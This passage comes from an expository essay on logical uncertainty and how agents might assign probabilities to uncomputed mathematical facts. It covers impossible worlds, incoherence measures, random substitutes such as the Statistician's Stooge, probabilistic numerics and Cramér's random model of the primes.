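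The same commenter asked whether the probabilities settle down as the agent does more work. They do if the stock stays fixed. There are finitely many worlds, and the agent deletes each one that the axioms refute after some finite number of theorems. After the last deletion, the probabilities stop changing. Neither Fallenstein nor the commenters could show that the probabilities approach a limit if the stock then grows. The example with A shows how they might not. Suppose twenty more sentences join the stock, each of which implies A. If A is false, all twenty must be false, so there are still 2¹⁰ worlds where A is false. If A is true, the twenty can take any combination of truth values, so there are 2²⁰ worlds where it is true. The probability of A jumps from 1/1,025 to 1,024/1,025, although the agent has settled none of the sentences in its stock. Adding further consequences of A could lower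 it again. Sentences listed in order of length may not arrive in such batches, but nobody in the discussion had a proof that they don't. Fallenstein also warned that letting the stock grow first and the number of theorems second might give a different answer. Other proposals avoid the question by assigning probabilities to whole theories from the start.

*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) uses Hintikka's constituents, a list of worlds that does not depend on sentence length. Each constituent describes a kind of world by stating which sorts of individual exist in it and how they are related, down to a fixed depth of nested "all" and "some". Suppose the language can express only one property, being red. At a depth of one there are four constituents: the world contains both red things and other things, only red things, only other things, or nothing at all. Standard logic assumes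 that something exists, so the last is impossible. Every sentence of a given depth, whatever its length, is equivalent to constituents joined by "or". The choice of basic properties still matters, and no general procedure can identify all the impossible constituents.

The number of constituents also grows extremely fast. For the language with one property, Huang's formula gives 256 at a depth of two and about 10¹⁵⁴ at a depth of three. Fallenstein's space has the same problem, since a stock of only 300 sentences gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds. The theorem that deletes a world describes that world in full, so the agent needs a separate theorem for each deletion. Fallenstein's own limits were far larger, with sentences of up to 3↑↑↑3 symbols. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s. The number of theorems, 4↑↑↑↑4, was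 larger still.

A program could in principle carry out the whole procedure, which was enough for Fallenstein, who wanted to define what expected utility over logical possibilities means. The procedure only half answers Savage, however. The agent learns by thinking and can estimate the value of further thought, but calculating its probabilities this way would take vastly more computation than computing the digit.

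### Inferring the worlds from choices

Economists usually look for probabilities and utilities that would account for a person's choices, without asking how the person calculates the probabilities. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, applies this approach to impossible worlds. In Lipman's example, an agent can take either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is, say, a 1, and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit is not a 1. The box then contains $200 in every consistent world, so a logically omniscient agent would take it. An agent that prefers the $100 must think the box might be empty, so a model of this agent needs an impossible world where the digit is a 1.

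Lipman gives three reasons for not simply starting with a list of all conceivable worlds, as Fallenstein later did:

- The usual theory assumes that an agent can rank every possible bet. With one consistent world, a bet is a single sum of money. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2, and each might have any of ten values, a bet becomes a list of at least 100,000 sums. It would be odd to model an agent's limited abilities by having it compare so many more options.
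- Some of the worlds are very peculiar. An agent that does not realise that 200 × 1 = 200 needs a world where the product is something else, and it is hard to justify including such a world before knowing anything about the agent.
- The theory relies on what the agent would prefer after learning various things. Nobody has sensible preferences about three envelopes after learning that the first contains $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

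Lipman therefore begins with preferences. For each consistent set of statements that someone might tell the agent, the model specifies what the agent would choose once it stops thinking about them. If two sets of statements are logically equivalent but lead to different choices, Lipman adds an impossible world where one set is true and the other is not.

Suppose that after someone tells the agent that A and "if A then B" are true, it will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if B is true. If they also tell it that B is true, it will pay the full dollar. B already follows from the first two statements, but hearing it changes how much the agent will pay, so the model needs a world where A and "if A then B" are true and B is not. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount, the price of 75 cents fits a model where the ordinary world, with all three sentences true, has three times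 the weight of the impossible one.

Lipman proves when this method works. Say that one set of statements is at least as informative to the agent as another if adding the second to the first would not change its choices, or if it responds to the two equivalent sets in the same way. Suitable worlds exist exactly when two conditions hold:

1. If X is at least as informative as Y, and Y is at least as informative as Z, then X is at least as informative as Z.
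2. X is at least as informative as a set of statements exactly when it is at least as informative as each statement in the set.

If a utility function can also represent the agent's preferences after each set of statements, and one of two further technical conditions holds, the agent acts as if maximising expected utility over the ordinary and impossible worlds together. Lipman requires the ordinary worlds to keep some weight whenever the agent's choices matter to it, because otherwise almost any behaviour would fit this description.

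The first condition prevents Lipman's method from representing an agent with a fixed time limit, the kind that most needs a theory of logical uncertainty. Suppose an agent has time for one step of inference. If told p₁, it works out p₂, and if told p₂, it works out p₃, but if told only p₁, it runs out of time before p₃. The condition would require p₁ to be as informative to this agent as p₃, because if every world with p₁ also contains p₂, and every world with p₂ also contains p₃, then every world with p₁ contains p₃. Bjerring and Skipper's chain of easy steps led back to omniscience for the same reason.

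Lipman's method can at least limit which impossible worlds the model needs. If the agent always recognises when one statement implies another single statement, all its impossible worlds can be built from ordinary ones in two steps: list the sentences true in all of several worlds, then combine such lists. In the three-sentence example, A is the only sentence true in both worlds 1 and 4, and "if A then B" is the only one true in all of worlds 1, 5 and 7. Combining these lists gives a world where A and "if A then B" are true and B is not, the world needed to explain the price of 75 cents.

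However, the agent's choices do not uniquely determine its probabilities, because Lipman places no restriction on what a bet pays in an impossible world. The price of 75 cents would also fit a model where the two worlds have equal weight and the ticket pays 50 cents in the impossible one, so nobody could tell from this choice whether the agent gives B a probability of 3/4 or 1/2.

Savage had suspected that any attempt to allow for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, though he admitted, in a passage Lipman quotes, that he was "unable to demonstrate" it. One familiar danger is an infinite regress, because deciding how much to think itself takes thought. Lipman avoids the regress by using expected utility only to describe what the agent does, so the agent never has to solve the harder problem. Lipman also suggests that an observer might infer the cost of thinking from how the agent's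 worlds change with the options on offer, since an agent should think harder when more is at stake and its worlds should then become more detailed. This doesn't help someone deciding whether to bet on a digit of π, because they need the probabilities in order to choose, and Lipman's method infers the probabilities from the choice.

### Ordinary worlds and measured incoherence

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way to do without impossible worlds. They use only ordinary possible worlds, accept that a person's probabilities will be incoherent by that standard, and measure how incoherent they are. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998) starts from the sure-loss argument. Because doubling every bet doubles the sure loss, the paper divides the loss by the amount at risk in the bets, either to the incoherent person or to the opponent. *Measures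 of incoherence* (2002) adds a neutral point of view. In 2019 Seidenfeld and colleagues suggested using these rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to A, 0.9 to "if A then B" and 0.5 to B, without noticing that the first two require B to have at least 0.8. The agent buys $1 tickets on A and on "if A then B" from an opponent for 90 cents each, and sells the opponent a $1 ticket on B for 50 cents. It has paid a net $1.30 and gets back at most $1 in every ordinary world, so it is sure to lose at least 30 cents. Its rate of incoherence is this sure loss divided by the most it could lose on the three bets taken separately, which is 90 + 90 + 50 cents, or $2.30. That gives about 13%. Dividing instead by the most the opponent could lose on the same bets, 70 cents, gives 43%. A neutral measure could divide by the total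 stakes of $3, which gives 10%.

In this example the agent can learn by thinking, without conditioning on a theorem and without any world where the truth table for "if" fails. If it begins to see the connection and raises the probability of B to 0.65, the neutral rate falls to 5%, and when that probability reaches 0.8, the rate falls to zero. The agent can also see how much incoherence remains and decide whether removing it is worth the effort.

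Incoherence can also be measured by the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares measures of this kind with measures based on sure losses, and recommends one of each. The two kinds can agree. In the example, the agent could become coherent by lowering its first two probabilities to 0.8 and raising the probability of B to 0.6, a change of 0.1 in each. If distance is defined as the largest change in any one probability, no coherent set of probabilities is closer, so the distance is 0.1, the same as the neutral rate.

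The measures work less well for a remote digit. Suppose the googolth digit of π is a 3 and the agent gives 1/10 to its being a 7. The agent will pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and this ticket loses in every ordinary world. The agent's rate of incoherence is 100% when measured against its own risk, because it loses everything it staked. That rate would be the same if it had given 7 a probability of 1/1,000. The rate is 10% when measured neutrally. The usefulness of incoherence as a guide therefore depends on the measure chosen.

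Even the neutral measure favors strange probabilities when the agent has to assign them to all ten values. If the agent gives each value 1/10, its worst bet is to sell a ticket on the 3 for 10 cents. The ticket is certain to pay $1, so the agent loses 90 cents on a stake of $1, a rate of 90%. If it gives each value 1/2 instead, it loses at most 50 cents on each ticket it buys or sells, so no combination of bets has a loss rate above 50%. Yet its probabilities add up to 5, and it would pay $5 for a set of ten tickets that everyone knows will pay $1 in total. An agent that only tried to keep this rate low would prefer 1/2 each to 1/10 each, whatever the digit turned out to be.

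The agent also needs to know the digit to calculate how incoherent its opinion about a single value is. With A and B, it could find the sure loss from a short truth table. With a 1/10 chance of a 7, the neutral rate is 90% if the digit is a 7 and 10% if it is not, and the agent cannot tell which without doing the computation it hoped to avoid. It could average the two rates, weighted by its probabilities, to decide whether the computation is worth doing. But it would then be giving weight to both cases, one of which is an impossible possible world.

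## Replacing a fixed quantity with a random one

Pretended randomness lets an agent assign probabilities to logical facts without using impossible worlds. The agent replaces a fixed quantity it cannot compute with a random one it can reason about, works out a probability for the random quantity, and uses that probability for the fixed one.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that people do much the same whenever they "randomize" a physical process. In a textbook published after his death, he gave the example of drawing a ball from an urn, putting it back and drawing again. The returned ball is probably near the top, so an exact prediction of the second draw would have to allow for where it landed and how it disturbed the others. People shake the urn instead, and then treat the second draw as if the first had made no difference. In his view, shaking makes the process too complicated to follow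 but does not make the draw random. He wrote that "randomization" really means "deliberately throwing away relevant information when it becomes too complicated for us to handle".

Jaynes (1990) also argued that probabilities express inferences about individual cases and need not describe physical tendencies. On this view, an uncomputed digit of π is much like a ball in a shaken urn, since in both cases the answer is already fixed and finding it would take too much work. But a person who shakes an urn never knew where the balls would end up, while someone who knows a formula for π already has all the information that determines the digit and has to ignore some of it to treat the digit as random.

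### Good's Statistician's Stooge

I. J. Good, who had recognised the problem of logical uncertainty in 1950, imagined an assistant called the Statistician's Stooge. The Stooge looks at the data and tells the Statistician only what he has asked to hear, so that he doesn't learn too much. Seidenfeld and colleagues used the Stooge in 2012 and 2019 to show how someone might learn a digit of π by ordinary statistics.

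Their Statistician knows that π begins 3.14159 but does not know the sixth decimal. Someone will pick a point at random inside a circle, and she wants the probability that it lands in a square whose four corners touch the circle. A circle of radius r has area πr² and the square has area 2r², so the probability is 2/π. From her five decimals she knows only that this is between 0.636618 and 0.636620. If someone offers her a ticket for 63.662 cents that pays $1 when the point lands in the square, she cannot tell whether the price is too high, because she doesn't know her own probability.

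The Stooge helps her as follows:

1. The Stooge draws a circle of radius √2 around the origin, which puts the square's corners at (±1, ±1). A point is in the square if both its coordinates are between −1 and 1, so the Stooge can check this without knowing π.
2. The Stooge picks 10¹⁶ random points in the circle and tells the Statistician how many landed in a certain region. She knows that someone could construct the region with ruler and compasses, but not that it is the square.
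3. The Statistician calls the region's share of the circle θ. She starts by treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then conditions on the Stooge's report.
4. The points land in the region with a frequency of 0.63661977236. The Statistician's probability that θ is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is now more than 0.999.
5. The Stooge, who knows that θ is 2/π, works out that every θ in this range makes π begin 3.141592. The Statistician's probability that the sixth decimal is a 2 is therefore at least 0.999, and the ticket is slightly too expensive.

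Her probabilities are coherent throughout. Coherence requires her to be certain of logical truths such as "the sixth decimal of π is a 2", but it doesn't require her to be certain of the size of an unidentified region. She can therefore be unsure about θ and learn about it by conditioning.

The method needs an enormous number of points. In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) ran a similar experiment, using 314 trillion known digits of π as their source of random numbers. They turned blocks of digits into 22.4 trillion points in a square and counted how many fell inside a quarter circle, which covers π/4 of the square. Their estimate of π was 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. Someone who knew only this estimate and its standard error would give a probability of about 64% to the sixth decimal being 3 and 35% to its being 2, the correct digit.

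Each further decimal takes about a hundred times as many points, so nobody could reach the googolth digit this way. Even the sixth decimal takes far more work to find with this method than to calculate. Six terms of Machin's formula, which Samora describes as the gold standard in William Shanks's day, are enough to show by hand that the sixth decimal is 2.

### Why the Stooge has to hide something

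Statisticians usually accept a principle of total evidence, which requires people to base their probabilities on all the relevant information they have. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the Stooge's method works only by breaking this principle. If the Stooge told the Statistician that the region was the inscribed square, she would know that θ was the constant 2/π and could no longer coherently be unsure of it. The Stooge can't dismiss the region's shape as irrelevant, because the Stooge needs it to decide whether each point counts.

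Seidenfeld and colleagues also ask how the Statistician could choose a substitute that reflects exactly what she knows about π, which the one in their example does not. She knows the first five decimals, so she should give the sixth a probability of about 1/10 of being a 2. But if all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the range that makes π begin 3.141592 has a probability of only about one in five million. She could correct this by considering only values of θ near 0.63662, but she would have no reason to do so unless she knew that θ was 2/π. The mistake does no harm with 10¹⁶ points, because the data overwhelm her starting probabilities, but it would matter a lot with only a few.

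Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to do without the Stooge and accept some incoherence. Nobody hides the value of θ from the person, who knows that it is 2/π but still spreads probability over its possible values and updates on the random points as if θ were an ordinary unknown rate. They prove that, as long as the probabilities of the data given each value of θ are coherent, the person's opinion will settle on the true value and the neutral rate of incoherence will fall to zero. For example, someone who starts by treating all values as equally likely will pay 50 cents for a contract worth 2/π dollars, or about 64 cents, so their rate of incoherence is about 14%. If 60 of the first 100 points land in the square, they will pay about 60 cents and the rate will fall to 4%.

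Some writers on decision theory think that ignoring information can be useful in itself. *How to Throw Away Information* observes that in many of the field's harder problems, it seems the agent should choose to forget something. The essay compares this to game players randomising their moves to confuse opponents, which is different from being unsure of a fact.

### A digit picked at random

Another substitution works for digits that are too remote to estimate. To assign a probability to the millionth digit of π being a 7, the agent considers a digit picked at random from the first N instead. There is one possible world for each position that could be picked. All these worlds are logically possible, because π has its true digits in each and only the picked position varies. The probability of a 7 is the share of 7s among the first N digits. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, has used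 the same method in decision theory.

The probability depends on which digits the agent picks from. Samora reports that Augustus De Morgan counted only 44 sevens among the 607 decimals of π that Shanks published in 1853. Someone who picked one of these decimals at random would have a 7.2% chance of getting a 7. De Morgan wondered whether the shortage was a property of π or an accident. The shortage is not very surprising, because if the digits had come from a fair ten-sided die, at least one of the ten values would be that rare roughly one time in ten. In the 1940s, D. F. Ferguson discovered that Shanks's digits near the end were wrong.

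Deciding which cases to compare a particular case with is known as the reference-class problem. It is easier to see with prime numbers than with digits of π, because the answer changes more. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a particular number N near a googol is prime, and it can see that N ends in 7 and is not divisible by 3. It could pick a random number from any of these classes:

| Class containing N | Share that are prime |
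|---|---|
| All numbers near N | about 1/230 |
| Those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | about 1/92 |
| Those that are also not divisible by 3 | about 1/61 |
| N alone | 0 or 1 |

The agent should not use 1/230, because most numbers would fail at least one of the two tests that N has passed. Smaller classes take more of the agent's knowledge into account, but the smallest contains only N, and the agent would have to solve the original problem to find the share of primes in it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the smallest class for which there are reliable statistics. This rules out the class containing only N, since the agent has no statistics for it, and favours 1/61.

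Reichenbach's advice does not always identify a single class, because a case can belong to two narrow classes that overlap. A narrow class may also be too small to be useful. For example, the googolth digit of π is at a position that is a power of ten. The tenth, hundredth and thousandth digits are 5, 9 and 9, but nobody would conclude from this that the googolth digit is probably a 9. Still, this class is narrower than "all digits of π", so the agent needs some reason to think that being at a power of ten makes no difference.

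### Is π normal?

If π is normal in base 10, a digit picked at random from its first N digits is a 7 with probability close to 1/10 when N is large. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is normal with probability 1. Mathematicians have proved normality for only a few specific numbers, most of them constructed for the purpose. The best-known example is Champernowne's constant, 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order.

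Nobody has proved that π is normal. Razeto and Rossi described this as an open question in August 2026, and nobody seems to have announced a proof since. *Abelian-normal decimal expansions (2026)* also calls the normality of naturally occurring constants such as π a major open problem. According to *Ternary Digits of Powers of Two (2025)*, David Bailey and Richard Crandall found a possible route to a proof for certain bases that depends on an unproved conjecture they called Hypothesis A.

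So far, the digits of π look random. Razeto and Rossi tested 314 trillion digits, split into 628 files, for how often each of the ten million possible seven-digit blocks appeared in each file. The counts varied as they would by chance. They point out that this is evidence of statistical randomness, but that the digits cannot be independent because the definition of π determines all of them.

Mathematicians can also test the assumption by using it to make a prediction. *Every Fifth Real Number is Evil (2025)* does this for "evil" numbers, whose decimal digits, added one at a time, reach a total of exactly 666. A random sequence of digits should do so about one time in five, because the average non-zero digit is 5 and the running total therefore lands on about a fifth of all whole numbers. When π was multiplied by each of the first 100,000 primes, 20.1% of the results were evil. For 100,000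 random numbers, the percentage would typically differ from 20% by about 0.13 percentage points, so the prediction was a good one.

None of these tests can establish how later digits behave. Scientific American's *Do the Digits of Pi Actually Contain All of Shakespeare?* points out that, for all anyone knows, there are no fives after the quadrillionth digit. In that case, a random pick from the digits computed so far would have a 1/10 chance of being a 5, but the googolth digit would have no chance.

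A proof of normality would rule this out, but it would not settle the reference-class problem. Powers of ten are so rare among whole numbers that the digits at those positions could all be 7s without affecting the long-run frequencies, so π could be normal and still have a 7 as its googolth digit for a systematic reason. An agent can use 1/10 without such a proof. If it has no reason to expect any digit to be more common than another, its expected share for each is 1/10, even if it suspects that the true shares are unequal.

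### Replacing a function with a random path

Numerical analysts face a similar problem when they cannot find the exact area under a curve. They know the curve's formula, and the area follows logically from it, but they have time to calculate the curve's height at only a few points. In 1988 the statistician Persi Diaconis described how to treat this as statistical inference, an idea he traced back to Henri Poincaré in 1896. The analyst pretends that the curve is a random path, conditions on the heights already calculated, and works out a probability distribution for the area.

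A simple choice of random path is Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a jittery particle. The changes in its height over separate intervals are independent, and the change over an interval of width h has mean 0 and variance proportional to h. The average of all the Brownian paths through two known points at the ends of an interval is the straight line between them. The expected area under the path is therefore the area under the line, which is the width of the interval times the average of the two heights. Adding these areas over all the intervals gives the trapezoidal rule, which students learn without any mention of probability.

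The random path also shows how far off the rule might be. If s and t are the distances of two points from the left end of the interval, the path's deviations from the straight line at those points have covariance min(s, t) − st/h. The variance of the area is the integral of this over all pairs of points:

∫₀ʰ ∫₀ʰ [min(s, t) − st/h] ds dt = h³/3 − h³/4 = h³/12.

If the analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into n equal intervals, each has width 1/n and the total variance is n × (1/n)³/12 = 1/(12n²). The standard deviation is therefore about 0.29/n.

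The area under the curve 4/(1 + x²) between 0 and 1 happens to be exactly π, so it is a convenient test:

| Intervals | Trapezoidal estimate | Standard deviation under Brownian motion | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0000 | 0.289 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 3.1000 | 0.144 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 3.1312 | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 3.1390 | 0.036 | 0.003 |

The estimates are good, but the analyst is much less confident in them than their accuracy warrants. Doubling the number of intervals halves the standard deviation but cuts the actual error to about a quarter, because Brownian paths are jagged everywhere and the real curve is smooth. Brownian motion gives smooth curves a total probability of zero, so the analyst's starting assumption rules out the real curve.

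Seidenfeld and colleagues' objection to the Stooge therefore applies here too. The analyst can see from the formula that the curve is smooth, but the Brownian model ignores this. Smoother random paths use more of what the analyst knows. For example, the areas swept out by Brownian paths form smoother paths. If the analyst uses these instead, conditioning gives cubic splines, which usually fit a smooth function better than straight lines do. But an analyst who used everything in the formula would know the area exactly and would not need a random path.

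Researchers now call this approach probabilistic numerics, and Philipp Hennig, Michael Osborne and Mark Girolami set out a programme for it in 2015. It is most useful when each calculation takes a lot of computing time. *Applications of logical uncertainty* gives the example of predicting how a protein, a long chain of atoms, will fold. The chain's sequence and the laws of physics together imply the answer, but a precise simulation would never finish. The essay suggests turning the laws of physics into starting probabilities for the fold, then updating them on experimental evidence such as X-ray readings.

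In the discussion below the essay, its author and readers mention existing methods that do part of this. One, by Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch, treats a function that is slow to compute as a Gaussian process, a random function (such as Brownian motion) whose values at nearby points tend to be similar. Once the function has been computed at a few inputs, the model gives a probability distribution for its value at every other input. Climate researchers can use models like this to predict what a simulation would show under slightly different conditions, and can then run it where the prediction is most uncertain.

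### Should possible worlds be dropped?

If a random substitute can provide the probabilities, an agent may not need possible worlds at all. The LessWrong blogger Ape in the Coat (username apeinthecoat102771) has argued for this since 2024. On this account, possible worlds are only a story people tell to explain probability theory, and the story fails even for coins. To justify giving heads a probability of 1/2, someone would have to imagine every way the whole world could be and check that each one was logically consistent. Nobody can do this, so people imagine a coin landing heads, notice nothing wrong, and assume that a consistent world matches it.

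Ape in the Coat would replace worlds with the outcomes of a "probability experiment", a series of trials that the person knows equally much about. A coin tossed under exactly the same conditions would always land the same way up, so a single toss has only one possible result. People give heads a probability of 1/2 because they group the toss with others they can't tell apart from it, about half of which land heads. The same method works for the 121,735,329th digit of π. A person knows exactly as much about many other digits, and about half of them are odd, so the probability that this one is odd is 1/2.

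One reader asked how to decide which information to ignore, since the person does know which digit the question is about. The reader and Ape in the Coat agreed that a piece of information is irrelevant if changing it would not change the answer. Ape in the Coat recommends generalising only as far as necessary. The person goes through the other digits one by one and includes each one they know neither more nor less about than the digit in question. If someone shows them a card with the answer on it, the digit in question no longer belongs with the rest.

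This test helps with the reference-class problem but does not remove it. To decide that a digit's position is irrelevant, the person must already believe that their probability should be the same at every position, which is what the method was supposed to justify. Counting does not settle the question either. Ape in the Coat says that anyone can do the experiment and see that half of the digits are odd, but a checked digit is no longer unknown, so all the evidence comes from digits outside the class. The person has to assume that the unknown digits resemble the checked ones. But anyone who bets on the next toss of a coin also assumes that it will resemble past tosses, so this difficulty supports the claim that coins and digits should be treated the same way.

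Other readers insisted that the two cases are different. One argued that there is a logically consistent world where everyone has made the same observations but the coin landed the other way, perhaps because the laws of physics are slightly different, while no consistent world has a different digit of π. Ape in the Coat replied that nobody knows how to construct such a world for the coin in enough detail to match everything a person has seen, and that it is unfair to demand this only for logical facts. When a second reader offered video games as examples of worlds with different physics, he answered that nobody could mistake one for the world they live in. A third reader had never seen anyone use possible worlds in probability theory and did not know whom the criticism was aimed at.

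A more serious objection was that assigning a probability to each separate fact is not enough. One commenter asked how to define the probability that P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) given that the trillionth digit of π is odd. Another explained that people had become interested in logical uncertainty because of decision theory. Suppose an agent wants to cooperate with another program only if that program will cooperate with it, but does not have time to run the program. The agent has to consider what else would be true if the program cooperated, and what else would be true if it didn't. Ape in the Coat agreed that this was an interesting question but said it was different from estimating a single digit, and harder.

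An agent can answer some questions of this kind with random substitutes. Each decimal digit of 10 − π is 9 minus the corresponding digit of π, so exactly one of the two is odd. If the agent replaces the googolth digits of both numbers with digits picked separately at random, it will assign a probability of about 1/4 to both digits being odd, even though they can't both be. If it picks a single random position and uses it for both numbers, it will correctly assign a probability of 0. But the agent has to know how the two numbers are related to see that they should share a position. With P = NP and a digit of π, there is no obvious position to share, and there is only one P = NP question to pick from.

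## Assuming independence to make calculation possible

An agent that sees no connection between P = NP and whether the trillionth digit of π is odd can treat them as independent. Two facts are independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If the agent gives P = NP a probability of 1/20 and gives the digit being odd a probability of 1/2, it gives both being true a probability of 1/40. If it then learns that the digit is odd, its probability for P = NP is still 1/20.

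Assuming independence also greatly reduces how many probabilities an agent has to choose. Suppose an agent is unsure about 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and in general the agent has to choose a probability for all but one of them, since the last follows from the probabilities adding up to 1. If it treats the facts as independent, it needs only 20 numbers, one per fact, and can find the probability of any combination by multiplying. Allowing for a connection between each pair of facts would add 190 numbers.

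In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask how likely it is that most of the 15 balls on a frictionless pool table will be on the left half after 20 seconds, if they all start at random positions on that half and move at the same speed in random directions. Describing the balls takes 60 numbers, because each ball needs two for its position and two for its velocity. No one could keep track of a probability distribution over all 60. If we assume the balls are independent, we only need to follow the distribution for a single ball, which involves four numbers, and the same method would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules. The answer is almost exactly 1/2. The method misses the possibility that all the balls set off nearly parallel to the dividing line, never collide and stay on the left. This is very unlikely, but after a long time it accounts for most of the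 small remaining bias towards the left.

### Primes as random draws

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed a random substitute for the prime numbers. In his model, each whole number n from 3 upwards is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of all the others. This probability is roughly the density of the real primes near n. If a statement is almost certainly true of the random set, that is a reason to expect it to be true of the real primes.

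Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. When Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had proved the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many such pairs. In Cramér's model, n and n + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln n × ln(n + 2)). Adding this up for every n below a million gives almost the same result as the integral

∫ dt/(ln t)² from 2 to 1,000,000 ≈ 6,247.

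Christiano and colleagues use the simpler formula N/(ln N)², which gives only about 5,240 for N = 1,000,000 because it ignores the higher density of primes among smaller numbers. Both estimates grow without limit as N increases, so the model gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

There are 8,169 pairs below a million, 31% more than the 6,247 the model predicts. If the model were right, the count would typically differ from the prediction by only about 80, so chance cannot explain the gap.

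G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had already worked out the necessary correction in 1923. Every prime except 2 is odd, and if n is odd then so is n + 2. Two independent numbers would both be odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the prediction should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the prediction. The probability that neither of two independent numbers is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But exactly one of n, n + 1 and n + 2 is a multiple of 3, and it is n + 1 a third of the time, so the probability for n and n + 2 is only 1/3. The prediction should therefore be multiplied by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p, the same reasoning gives a factor of p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

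| Divisors allowed for | Total multiplier | Predicted pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,247 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.406 | 8,785 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.367 | 8,541 |
| All primes | 1.320 | 8,248 |
| True count | | 8,169 |

The fully corrected prediction is within 1% of the true count, a difference small enough to be chance. But someone who noticed only that primes are odd would have replaced 6,247 with 12,494, much further from the true count. Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. In their example, A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and someone with no further information estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the original estimate was closer.

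### Consecutive primes and Maier's theorem

The only consecutive numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The uncorrected model, however, gives n and n + 1 almost the same probability of both being prime as n and n + 2. It therefore predicts about 6,250 such consecutive pairs below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in all. Hardy and Littlewood's method removes this mistake because its factor for divisibility by 2 is zero for consecutive numbers.

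An agent should therefore not bet everything on a conclusion just because a random model gives it a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons to doubt such an estimate. The quantity might differ from its expected value by chance, or someone might discover a connection that the model left out. The model's probabilities account only for the chance variation.

In 1985 Helmut Maier found a less obvious failure of Cramér's model. Consider the stretch of numbers from x to x + (ln x)³. When x is a googol, this contains about 12 million numbers, and the model predicts about 53,000 primes, give or take 230, or 0.4%. As x grows, the ratio of the number of primes in the model to the expected number approaches 1 with probability 1. The same is true if the exponent is any fixed number above 2. Maier proved that for every such exponent there is a fixed positive percentage by which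 the real primes keep deviating. However far one goes, some stretches have too many primes by at least that percentage, and others have too few by at least as much.

The cause is that divisibility by one prime is not quite independent of divisibility by others. A number near a million is prime if no prime below 1,000 divides it. If these conditions were independent, the probability of meeting them all would be (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5) and so on up to 997, or about 8.1%, but the correct figure is about 7.2%. Maier looked at stretches of numbers that begin just after a multiple of P, the product of all the primes up to some limit. Adding a multiple of P to a number does not change which of these small primes divide it, so the numbers with no small prime factors fall in the same positions as they do just after zero. Depending on the length of the stretch, it has slightly more or fewer of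 these numbers than average. Any primes in the stretch must be among them, and Maier showed that some such stretches have a matching surplus or shortage of primes.

In 1995 Andrew Granville suggested changing Cramér's model so that it first removes the multiples of small primes and then raises the probability for the numbers that remain. Cramér's model suggests that the largest gaps between primes near x are about (ln x)², or 53,000 near a googol, while Granville's suggests that they can be at least 12% larger. Mathematicians usually trust Cramér's model for questions about the primes as a whole and are more cautious about using it for short stretches, but Christiano and colleagues point out that this is an informal judgement.

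### Coin flips and the Riemann hypothesis

In 1931 the French mathematician Arnaud Denjoy argued for the Riemann hypothesis by assuming independence. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from its expected value. Denjoy's argument uses the Möbius function μ(n). If the square of a prime divides n, μ(n) is 0. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0.

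Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε above 0, M(x) grows no faster than x^(1/2 + ε). About 61% of whole numbers have no square factor, so if the signs of μ(n) for these numbers were independent flips of a fair coin, M(x) would have a standard deviation of about √(0.61x) = 0.78√x. With probability 1, such a sum stays within x^(1/2 + ε) once x is large enough, which would make the Riemann hypothesis true. For x = 1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 780, and M(x) is actually 212.

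The signs are not independent, because the values at the primes determine all the others. For example, μ(6) has to equal μ(2) × μ(3). In 1944 Aurel Wintner dealt with this by flipping coins only for the primes and multiplying to find the remaining signs. He proved that the limit on the sum holds with probability 1 in this model too, so Denjoy's conclusion still follows.

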